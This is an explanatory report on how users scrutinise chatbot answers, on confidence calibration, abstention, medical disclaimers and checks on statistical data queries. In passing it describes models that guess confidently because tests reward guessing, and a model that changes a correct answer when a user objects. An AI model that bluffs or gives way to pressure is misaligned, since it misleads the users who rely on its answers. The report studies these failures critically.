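Logs of ordinary conversations show what users do when they choose their own questions, outside experiments in which they know they are being studied. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed two large collections, one of conversations that users had shared publicly and one from people who had agreed to have theirs recorded. Most of the conversations were with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity, and the latest date from October 2025.

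A language model sorted users' replies into categories. Biswas and Lin counted 368,644 cases in which an answer contained a claim or recommendation that could be checked and the user's next message engaged with it. The reply could do one of three things:

- Check the answer, for example by asking "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"
- Challenge it, by pointing out an error or proposing something different.
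- Accept it, by carrying on without doing either.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. Among conversations with at least five such answers, users in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged at least about 71% of them. Conversations this sceptical were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0% of conversations) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). Technical problems may prompt more questions partly because users find out quickly when a solution fails, for example when a program doesn't run. A user who is given a wrong unemployment rate gets no such signal.

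Biswas and Lin also looked at whether the answers gave users a way to check them. About 31.9% invoked some outside authority, such as research, experts or an official report, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Software detected the appeals to authority, and in a small check, a third of the passages it flagged didn't invoke one. Correcting for this reduces the share to about 21%, still some 16 times the share with an address. An answer that refers to "official statistics" without a link sounds as if somebody has verified it, but doesn't give the user a source to open.

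The share of answers with a web address probably understates how often users saw links. Perplexity is designed to cite sources, yet only 0.5% of its answers in the collection included a web address, which suggests that many links were lost when conversations were saved. The main chatbots also now offer web search as a standard feature, and answers based on a search usually include links.

The logs also can't show how often people accept wrong answers, for several reasons:

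- Biswas and Lin didn't establish which answers were right. Accepting a correct answer is sensible, and some of the users who challenged an answer were themselves wrong.
- The records contain no clicks on sources and no searches elsewhere. Somebody who looked up a figure on Eurostat's website, found that it was right and carried on counts as accepting it.
- An answer counts only if the user wrote another message. People who got a figure and closed the window are missing, and they may be the ones who checked least.
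- People who share their conversations may differ from those who don't, and they probably share few conversations about their own blood tests.

The classification was fairly reliable where Biswas and Lin tested it. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, though nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed. The 28.7% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often users in these collections questioned an answer in the conversation, but it is weak evidence of how many errors they caught. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is also asking the same system again, like the participants who took their doubts back to the chatbot in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

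### How many errors get through

The number of wrong answers that people accept depends on how often the model is wrong and on how many of its errors they notice:

wrong answers accepted = number of answers × error rate × (1 − share of errors noticed)

Suppose a chat interface gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. The following rates are hypothetical:

| Who reads the answers | Share of errors noticed | Errors caught | Errors accepted |
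|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 10% | 5 | 45 |
| Specialist who checks each answer | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Specialist who defers to the model | 40% | 20 | 30 |

The specialist who defers still catches four times as many errors as the layperson. But she lets through three times as many as she would if she checked properly, so her review protects against errors much less than her expertise suggests. A drop from 80% to 40% in the share of errors she catches is plausible. The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study got 82.3% of their ratings right when the suggestions were correct and 45.5% when they were wrong, although that isn't quite the same measure.

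A better model reduces accepted errors less than one might expect. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* points out that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so clinicians are even less able to detect the remaining failures. Suppose an improved model makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers. If the specialist still notices 80% of them, she accepts 4. But if the model's accuracy leads her to relax and she notices only 40%, she accepts 12, more than the 10 she accepted with the worse model.

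The layperson noticed few errors to begin with, so checking less makes little difference. Even if she stops checking altogether, the better model reduces the errors she accepts from 45 to 20. Better models should therefore help most where no specialist was checking the data. Where a specialist used to check the data and now approves a model's output, some or all of the gain could disappear.

The table also doesn't account for some errors being easier to notice than others. A layperson might spot a youth unemployment rate of 200%, but she is unlikely to question 20% when the right answer is 8%. As models improve, the obvious errors tend to disappear first, as they did in the database systems described earlier. The share of errors that a layperson notices could then fall even if she reads just as carefully.

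### Rejecting correct advice

People can also reject correct answers. Someone who rejected all 1,000 answers would accept no errors but would lose 950 correct answers. The number of errors accepted is therefore not enough to judge how well people use a chatbot.

Even a small tendency to reject correct answers adds up because there are so many of them. Suppose the specialist who catches 40 of the 50 errors also wrongly rejects 4% of the 950 correct answers. She then makes 38 mistaken rejections, nearly as many as the errors she catches. If she just looks up the figure again, each one takes her a few minutes. The consequences could be far worse for a patient who ignores correct advice to go to the emergency department. In the Oxford trial, people who consulted a chatbot often failed to use a correct suggestion when it appeared among several others.

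A user who disputes a correct answer can also cause the model to change it, as happened in the UNESCO tests on climate questions. The objection would appear in the logs as scrutiny.

Researchers have long known that people may give up on an algorithm after seeing it make even a minor mistake, and that they judge it more harshly than a human adviser. This is called algorithm aversion. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people react to errors by a generative AI tool that draws diagrams. The 577 participants, all American adults, first watched it attempt ten diagrams. Depending on the group, it failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

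Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, it makes sense to bid exactly what the chance is worth. If the tool keeps succeeding nine times out of ten, for example, the chance is worth 90% of 50 cents, or 45 cents.

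| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value if the tool continued at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People who saw more errors bid less for the tool, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while its value fell by 20. Participants undervalued the most reliable version the most. Distrust does not explain the whole gap, because participants also had to write the tool's instructions, which takes effort and can go wrong, and some people dislike gambling even at good odds.

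Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. The average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. People in this experiment responded to how often the tool failed, but not clearly to whether it failed on easy or hard diagrams. This could mislead them about language models, which can fail at simple tasks and succeed at hard ones. A model that summarises a medical record well may still misjudge how urgent a case is, and users can learn little about either task from its overall success rate.

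The participants could also compare each diagram with the sketch it was supposed to match, so they saw every failure. Someone who asks a chatbot about official statistics has no such reference and sees only the failures she can recognise. She may stop using it because it misspelled her town's name, or keep trusting it for years while it gives her unemployment ratios instead of unemployment rates.

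## How a model can signal the limits of its answer

A user who can't recognise most of a chatbot's failures needs some warning of them with the answer. The usual warning is a confidence signal, a number, label or phrase that indicates how likely the answer is to be right. Chatbots also link to sources, add disclaimers and sometimes decline to answer. A signal can be about any of four things, and it helps only if the user can tell which.

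Suppose a woman asks how many young people in her town are unemployed, and the chatbot answers "20%":

| What the signal concerns | What might be wrong | A useful signal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model understood the question | She wanted the share of all young people, which is 8% | "I took this to mean the unemployment rate, which leaves out students who aren't looking for work." |
| Whether the data are fit for the question | The figure comes from a small survey | "The true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 28%." |
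| Whether the answer is right | The model read last year's column | A low confidence figure, or a link to the exact table |
| Whether the matter needs a specialist | She plans to allocate money based on the figure | "Check with the statistical office before you use this for funding." |

A single confidence number can't show where the doubt in an answer comes from. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the model interpreted the user's question correctly, a 90% chance that the data are suitable for answering it and a 95% chance that the model extracted the right figures from them. If these are independent, the chance that the answer is what the user needs is 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 51%. A user who sees only "51% confident" might look for a better source, although the source is probably fine. Most of the doubt would disappear if the user specified which measure they wanted.

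Whether an answer needs a specialist's check depends on what happens if it is wrong, as well as on how likely it is to be right. A 95% chance of being right is enough for a pub quiz but too low for choosing a dose of medicine.

### Calibration

Most research on confidence concerns only whether the answer is right. If a model attaches 80% confidence to 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right. Researchers call this match between confidence and accuracy calibration, and they often measure it by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence:

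expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − confidence|)

For example, a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them with 90% confidence and 40 with 60%:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.40 × 0 = 0 |

The expected calibration error is 0.09, so the model's confidence is off by 9 percentage points on average. All of the error comes from answers given with 90% confidence, which users are least likely to check.

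A low calibration error doesn't make a confidence figure useful. This model got 69 of its 100 answers right. If it had attached 69% to every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but the figure wouldn't have helped the user decide which answers to check. The measure also doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough, and the result depends on how researchers group the answers.

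Calibration can also fail on unfamiliar questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which a model's confidence became unreliable when the questions differed from those used to tune it. A chatbot that is well calibrated on general knowledge could therefore be badly calibrated on genetic reports.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

There are three main ways to get one:

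- Token probabilities. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next piece. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test, its probability can serve as the confidence. This works less well for a paragraph, where a low probability may only mean that there were other ways to word it. Many companies don't give outsiders access to these probabilities.
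- Stated confidence. The user or developer asks the model for a percentage, which works with any chatbot. But the percentage is generated text, like the rest of the answer.
- Agreement between repeated answers. The system puts the same question to the model several times and counts how often the answers match, which multiplies the computing cost.

A model's stated confidence may measure something other than accuracy. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered questions, reported their confidence, and later had the chance to withhold an answer. Their reported confidence predicted whether they would stick to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The models still withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so they had some information about their own errors.

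ChatGPT gave the columnist Geoffrey Fowler heart grades that varied between F and B. A product that ran his question five times and compared the answers before replying could have detected the disagreement and withheld the grade. But repeated answers can also agree on a mistake, just as the four models in the Dutch benchmark sometimes all chose wrong codes on the same question.

None of these methods reliably detects a misunderstood question. A model that always takes "how many young people are unemployed" to mean the unemployment rate will answer 20% every time, with high confidence, even when the user needed the 8%.

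### Why models guess

When its confidence is low, a model can abstain, or decline to answer all or part of a question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models rarely abstain because developers train and grade them in ways that reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

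Kalai and colleagues' main example is a question about a stranger's birthday. On a test that counts only right answers, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will beat an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they looked at, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

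OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table follow from its figures:

| | GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% |
| Score out of 100 if each wrong answer costs a point | −4 | −51 |

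o4-mini ranks higher by number of right answers, but it was wrong nearly three times as often as GPT-5 thinking mini. GPT-5 thinking mini is clearly the better model for a user who can't recognise a wrong answer, although it also gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target, *t*, in their instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, then:

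expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence *p* is greater than the target *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with 95% confidence should answer, since its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain.

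The proposal is sensible, but the argument shows only that guessing is the best strategy on current tests, not how much of it would stop if the tests changed. Guessing also has other causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones. Models also have trouble with facts that rarely appear in their training data. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Many figures in official statistics are probably at least as rare on the web as a minor celebrity's birthday.

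Web search supplies some of the missing facts, but a test that counts only right answers still rewards a guess when the search fails. The proposed scoring also doesn't address misunderstood questions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error leaves out cases such as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones.

### How well current models do

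*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, all now old, on six sets of questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones.

In one set of questions, the models had to predict the age at which somebody would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. They also had to estimate the chance that their prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could calculate the true chance from American life tables. On average, the models estimated a 34.2% chance of being within one year, but the true chance was 9.6%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average calibration error of 0.037 on this set, compared with 0.150 for the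 other models.

If this pattern holds for specialist data, confidence figures will be least reliable on the difficult questions that used to require a specialist.

A newer test, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gave 15 models 200 previously unpublished multiple-choice questions. The models could hardly have known the answers to some of them, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each answer's score was the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average is called the Brier score, and lower is better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.06 at 25%. Guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence gives an average of 0.1875.

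Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both scoring 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating their true chance of being right. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.367), one of Google's newest models in the test, so good calibration in a company's best model doesn't carry over to its smaller ones.

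The paper emphasises that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wasn't the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration are separate abilities, because its Brier score matched the top-scoring model's to three decimal places, and the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Models that were reasonably accurate but still scored worse than random guessing are better evidence.

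Progress on abstention has been uneven. According to Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set a record in April 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test, by answering 57% of questions correctly. But when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten instead of abstaining, so by that account more than a third of all its answers were wrong.

Error rates for systems that abstain can also mislead. Suppose a system answers only 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 30 of those wrong. Its developer can truthfully report that only 3% of questions led to a wrong answer, but 30% of the answers users receive are wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* draws this distinction for a technique called conformal abstention, which can limit the first percentage but not necessarily the second.

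Fewer researchers have tested whether models signal that a question is unclear. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and removed the main thing each one referred to. For example, they replaced "Geronimo" with "this chief" in a question about which tribe he led. Five models with downloadable weights asked for the missing information, or declined to answer, only 33.7% of the time. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% when the question was complete. The models mentioned what they had assumed, or that something was missing, in only 27 of the 471 answers (5.7%).

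The wording of the answers gave little warning of errors. Across both versions of the questions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". A reader who was shown one right and one wrong answer and guessed that the more hedged one was wrong, tossing a coin when they were equally hedged, would be correct 56% of the time.

The models were told to be concise and had little or no time to reason, and the best closed models may well do better. But the missing information in this test was obvious. Someone who asks about unemployed young people gives no sign that the question has two meanings, so a model is probably less likely to ask which one they mean.

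### How readers respond to confidence signals

Good calibration in a model helps users only if they can tell how confident the model is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues had people read models' answers with explanations and judge how likely each answer was to be correct. The models' confidence matched their accuracy much better than the readers' estimates did. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' ordinary explanations evidently didn't convey the uncertainty that the researchers could measure.

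The obvious way for a model to signal doubt is to state it in words or numbers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kim and colleagues (2024) found phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." affect how much people rely on an answer, though the effect depends heavily on the exact wording.

Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong. For example, one recommended a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Depending on the group, the screenshot also showed:

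- a label for high or low confidence, either plain or in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, which was 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources, with or without a sentence about how well they agreed
- nothing extra

People rated answers labeled high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those labeled low confidence 3.62. The researchers had assigned the labels without regard to correctness, yet ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by about the same amount. Both effects were small, and most people seem to have found wrong answers about as convincing as right ones, even when warned of low confidence.

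After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust in the chatbot, while correctness had a very large effect. This doesn't count much against confidence signals, because a percentage is no longer useful once people know that an answer is wrong. The indicator's small effect before then is the bigger concern, because somebody who asks a chatbot about a blood test rarely finds out whether the answer was right.

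The experiment may understate how effective a good signal could be. Participants saw a single screenshot and had no decision to make. The label they saw was unreliable, and they had no chance to learn over time whether to trust it.

People also disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. She would have no reason to check an answer marked "85% confident", even though roughly one in seven answers with an 85% chance of being right would be wrong.

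Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed exact, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust of any indicator. Lower trust may be appropriate when the figure is 30%, so this result doesn't show that percentages work badly. A number next to a word would probably help, as with the IPCC's probability terms, but only if the chatbot also explains what the number measures.

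Confident mistakes damaged trust more than hesitant ones, so Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. That would make sense for gardening advice, but a chatbot that attaches low confidence to everything is also badly calibrated, and people may reject its correct answers. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer led people to reject correct answers, although it also reduced overreliance.

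### What source links add

The evidence for showing sources is better than the evidence for confidence signals. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that sources made people less likely to rely on incorrect answers and more likely to rely on correct ones. Confidence signals should ideally do the same, but a signal that raises or lowers trust in every answer can't. Contradictions within an explanation also made people less likely to rely on incorrect answers. A chatbot could similarly warn users by showing them when its answers to the same question disagree.

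Sources help only if they are sound and people look at them. Kim and colleagues found that sources reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it, and they note that junk pages and broken links presumably wouldn't help. Warren and colleagues cite other research in which people often didn't open the links. In their own survey of 1,000 users, looking at the chatbot's sources was one of the most common ways to check an answer, while asking it for a confidence rating was one of the least common. But one interviewee said she would skip the sources when in a hurry.

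Interviewees preferred to see the relevant passage next to the claim, which takes less effort than opening a website. For statistics, readers are also more likely to notice that the model answered a different question if they see an excerpt with the column heading instead of only a link.

### Disclaimers and referrals

A general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor", describes the system instead of the answer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, gave 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in only 9.6% of its answers to questions about test results.

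Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give advice. They didn't count advice to see a doctor, which remains very common. In July 2025, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues put 227 questions from real patients to four models, and 97% of the 908 answers recommended seeing a professional (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026).

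Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, asked 41 models, including several from 2026, about mental health cases. Of 35,055 answers, 85% advised consulting a professional and 11% contained a disclaimer. The 85% figure may be too high, because a language model classified the answers and found such advice more often than human reviewers did. Disclaimer rates varied greatly between models, with no clear trend from older to newer ones. Twenty-one models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%.

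Models may give fewer warnings when a question includes an image. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, 82.8% of answers to text questions had a disclaimer, compared with 28% of answers to questions with images. Only 50 answers involved images, but the gap matters because interpreting a patient's scan requires training.

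Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting the disclaimer matters more than including one, because the same disclaimer in every answer can't help users tell a good answer from a bad one, and they may soon stop reading it.

There is little evidence on whether disclaimers change behaviour. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers made little difference to users and another in which people who heard one were more likely to contact a health professional. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short texts with a disclaimer at the top, at the bottom or not at all, and found no significant effect of placement. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for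 a banner at the top, so the ratings can hardly have measured the disclaimer's influence.

Advice to see a doctor has the same weakness if it appears in nearly every answer, but its urgency can still be informative. Reis and colleagues found that all four models gave stronger advice for more urgent cases. Of the 213 answers that told the patient to get help urgently, only 15 (7%) were for cases that two human raters had judged low-urgency. The models were worse at identifying all the urgent cases. GPT-4o, which recommended urgent help least often, did so in at most 21 of the 40 high-urgency cases. Some of those 40 patients may have needed a prompt appointment rather than an ambulance, and all four models are old.

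A referral can also replace information. Flathers and colleagues presented the same cases to models from the perspective of a clinician, a relative or the patient. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder. When the user asked a general question about what to do, the models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, the share rose to 79%. The models could evidently provide the information, but patients usually had to know to ask about medication. A doctor might also wait to name a drug, but she could prescribe it later.

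### A better answer to "grade my heart health"

Fowler's request for a grade raises all four issues. The following answer is for a hypothetical user who has connected watch data and medical records:

> I can't give your heart a meaningful grade, because medicine has no agreed scale for turning watch data into one. I've assumed you want to know your risk of heart disease, but I can look at your fitness instead if that's what you meant. Your watch puts your VO2 max at 35. Independent tests found such estimates 13% too low on average, so the true value could be about 40. Your resting heart rate went up in March 2023, but you also changed watches that month. Doctors estimate heart risk from facts such as age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Your records include a cholesterol test from May [link to the result] but no blood pressure reading since 2023. I suggest having your blood pressure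 measured, then asking your doctor to work out your risk. This can wait for a routine appointment unless you have symptoms. Chest pain that doesn't go away or sudden trouble breathing is an emergency that needs an ambulance.

Each part has a reason:

- The answer declines to give a grade. Calibration only makes sense for answers that can turn out to be right or wrong, and nothing that happens later could show that a heart deserved a C. A reply of "C, 80% confident" would therefore look precise without meaning anything.
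- It states how the model interpreted the question, which the models in Sadi and colleagues' test hardly ever did. A clarifying question at the start would also work, but here most of the answer is useful for either meaning.
- It puts the measurement error next to the VO2 max figure, with its size and direction, instead of ending with a general reminder that watches can be inaccurate.
- It mentions the new watch because the user can confirm from memory when he bought it. He can then judge for himself whether the rise in his heart rate is likely to be real.
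- It links to the cholesterol result, so he can check that the model found the right test, and identifies the missing measurement. "Your records may be incomplete" would be just as true but wouldn't tell him what to do.
- It explains what the doctor is for and how soon to go. Nearly every medical answer recommends a professional, so the reason and the timing are the informative parts.

The answer doesn't include an overall confidence percentage, because a single number would combine doubts about the question, the watch and the records, and those doubts call for different responses. It also doesn't include a statement that the chatbot isn't a doctor. A company might want one for legal reasons, but it wouldn't help the user interpret his results.

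Nobody seems to have tested an answer like this against a letter grade. Users might well prefer the grade, because it is shorter and is what they asked for. If so, a company that trains its models on users' ratings would be training them to give grades. A better test than ratings would be to count how many people given each kind of answer had their blood pressure measured in the following month.

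## Ways to put checks back around the model

Warnings only help users who read them. Other checks don't depend on users' attention, because software or a specialist carries them out before users see the answer, or reviews a sample of answers afterwards. These checks can replace several of the jobs an intermediary did, but most still leave users to work out what they need.

### Fetching the published figure

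The IMF's StatGPT queries an official database to avoid the made-up growth rates that ChatGPT gave the IMF's testers. Suppose a user asks how fast Canada's economy grew in 2024:

1. The system works out what kind of request this is. Tebrake lists separate agents for data queries, background knowledge, questions about which datasets exist, and general questions.
2. The model turns the question into codes for the country, the indicator and the period. The codes follow SDMX, an international standard for describing and exchanging statistics.
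3. The query goes to a database of official statistics.
4. The database returns the published figure, and StatGPT passes it on.

Tebrake describes this as a query that the user controls. Anyone who can read the query can see, for example, that the system interpreted "grew" as annual growth in real GDP.

StatGPT spares users the work of finding the official number and copying it correctly, but it doesn't reliably choose the right one among similar numbers. Someone who asks about government debt, for example, could get the net figure when they need the gross one.

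There is little evidence on how often StatGPT picks the right series for a member of the public. Tebrake and colleagues say that it retrieves the exact published figure every time, which follows from the design once the query is right. EPAM, the software company that built it with the IMF, reports that more than 100 people from statistical organisations and the institutions behind SDMX evaluated version 2.0 on eight public datasets. Those testers presumably knew what the series were called, so their experience is weak evidence of how well the system works for people who don't.

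Tests of other systems that query official data give a rough idea of the risk. In Necula's Eurostat benchmark, about one in five of the programs that ran gave a wrong result without an error message, even in the best conditions. In the Dutch benchmark, models also had to find the tables. Lageweg and colleagues report that the best result there was 10% in English and 5% in Dutch on the strictest measure, which counts an answer as wrong even if only its layout is off.

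An exact figure may also need a caveat. Statistics Netherlands changed how it calculates electricity prices in its consumer price index in 2023, so a comparison of 2022 with 2024 partly reflects the new method. A statistician would mention this, but StatGPT can do so only if the office has recorded the change in a form that the system retrieves. This is one reason Tebrake and colleagues want statistical offices to improve their metadata. Data Stewards concludes that the burden of making chatbots accurate is shifting to the offices that produce the data.

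The system also has to be connected to the right source. According to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, StatGPT was not connected to Britain's statistical services in October 2025, although those services already offered the kind of interface it needs.

### Checking queries against the data

A database accepts any well-formed query, but software can compare the query with what the data contain before running it. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, describe a system called RADAR that does this for AI agents analyzing collections of files. The agent has to state each step in a fixed form, such as which tables it is using and what it wants to do with them. RADAR keeps a record of what the agent has seen in those tables and checks the next step against it:

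- *Filters.* Suppose the agent filters for "United States", but the country column contains only "USA" and "Canada". RADAR rejects the query and returns the real values. It does this only if it has a complete list of the values in the column, since a value missing from a preview may appear further down.
- *Joins.* One task called for two top-five rankings side by side. Another system combined them without saying which rows belonged together, which paired every row with every other and produced a neat table of 25 rows. RADAR stops such a query and requests a rule for matching the rows.
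- *Empty results.* If a query runs but finds nothing, RADAR looks at the filters and joins and reports possible causes. An empty result can be correct, so the agent decides whether to keep it.

RADAR skips a check when the query is too complicated for it or when it lacks the necessary information. The query then runs as usual.

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an agent in which a language model repeatedly reviews its own plan and results. Both used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 1,054 tasks. The last three rows are estimates from the percentages in the paper:

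| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| No result delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Wrong scope or selection | about 171 | about 161 |
| Wrong transformation, such as a bad join | about 120 | about 38 |
| Other silent errors | about 114 | about 90 |

Silent errors fell by 29%, and about 70% of that drop came from fewer transformation errors. Errors of scope, such as using the wrong rows or the wrong file, hardly changed and now make up more than half of the total. RADAR can detect a filter value that doesn't exist, but not one that exists and is wrong. In a query for small Dutch schools, for example, the check would reject a code that appears nowhere in the table but accept A041907, the code for the next size up.

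The validation checks account for only part of the improvement. When Yan and colleagues switched them off, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they instead removed the part of RADAR that reads the source files closely before the analysis starts, the count rose to 409. Looking at the data first, as a good analyst does, seems to matter at least as much as catching bad queries later.

RADAR was also faster than DS-STAR on one of the three sets of tasks, taking 89 seconds per task compared with 307. It scored 0.723 on that set, compared with 0.768 for human experts in an earlier study. On another set, its accuracy fell from 86% to 81% on easy questions but rose from 23% to 47% on hard ones.

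Although these were analysts' tasks with detailed instructions, 28% of the results that RADAR delivered were wrong with no warning. A layperson's question would leave more room for errors of scope. RADAR does part of a specialist's work in judging the data, but it cannot determine whether the user wanted the unemployment rate or the ratio, because both are in the table.

### Showing the work

If software can't check whether a query fits the question, the system can show the query to somebody who can. This makes an error visible, but only to someone who reads and understands the query.

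Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, tested this with 20 professionals and graduate students who knew SQL, the usual language for database queries. Half of them typed questions in English, and a system based on GPT-4o wrote SQL queries that they could read and edit. The other half wrote their own SQL. The group with the AI system took 31% less time per query but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for the others. With ten people in each group, the gap in accuracy could be due to chance, and it narrows from 18 points to 14 without one session in which the system kept timing out.

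Both groups produced about the same number of right answers per hour (4.6 with the AI system and 4.2 without). People using the system spent their time checking queries instead of writing them. Positive remarks during a task didn't reliably predict a right answer. GPT-4o is an old model, and a better one would leave fewer errors to find, but these users could read the queries and still missed many of them.

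Most people who ask a chatbot for a statistic can't read SQL, so the system has to translate the query back for them. Ipeirotis and Zheng review several attempts:

- One tool splits a query into steps and shows the result of each on a small sample of data. Some users had trouble following how it combined tables.
- Another asks the user about the parts it is unsure of. In a later comparison of ways to correct queries, people liked this kind of dialogue least, and it often introduced new errors.
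- SQLucid explains each step in plain language, highlights the matching part of the query and lets the user edit the explanation. In a study with 30 people, its users completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% for two other tools, and the gap between novices and experts narrowed.

The SQLucid result is encouraging, but study participants who were told to find errors probably read more carefully than someone who just wants a number.

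Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* that the model commit to a short "execution contract" before it writes the query. The contract lists the tables, filters, grouping and calculation, so software can check the query against it. For the town's unemployment figure, part of the contract might read "people aged 15 to 24; unemployed divided by labour force". This is much easier to read than SQL, but the user still has to know what "labour force" means.

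In a trial on 100 database questions with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, the contract raised the number of right answers only from 20 to 24, which could easily be chance. Dutta and Moharir also checked whether each query did what the question required. Queries that failed this check produced 11 of the 20 right answers without a contract, apparently by luck, and 11 of the 24 with one. The check compared each query with a reference query, so it may have failed some valid alternatives. Without a contract, 39 queries passed the check, but only nine of them gave the right answer.

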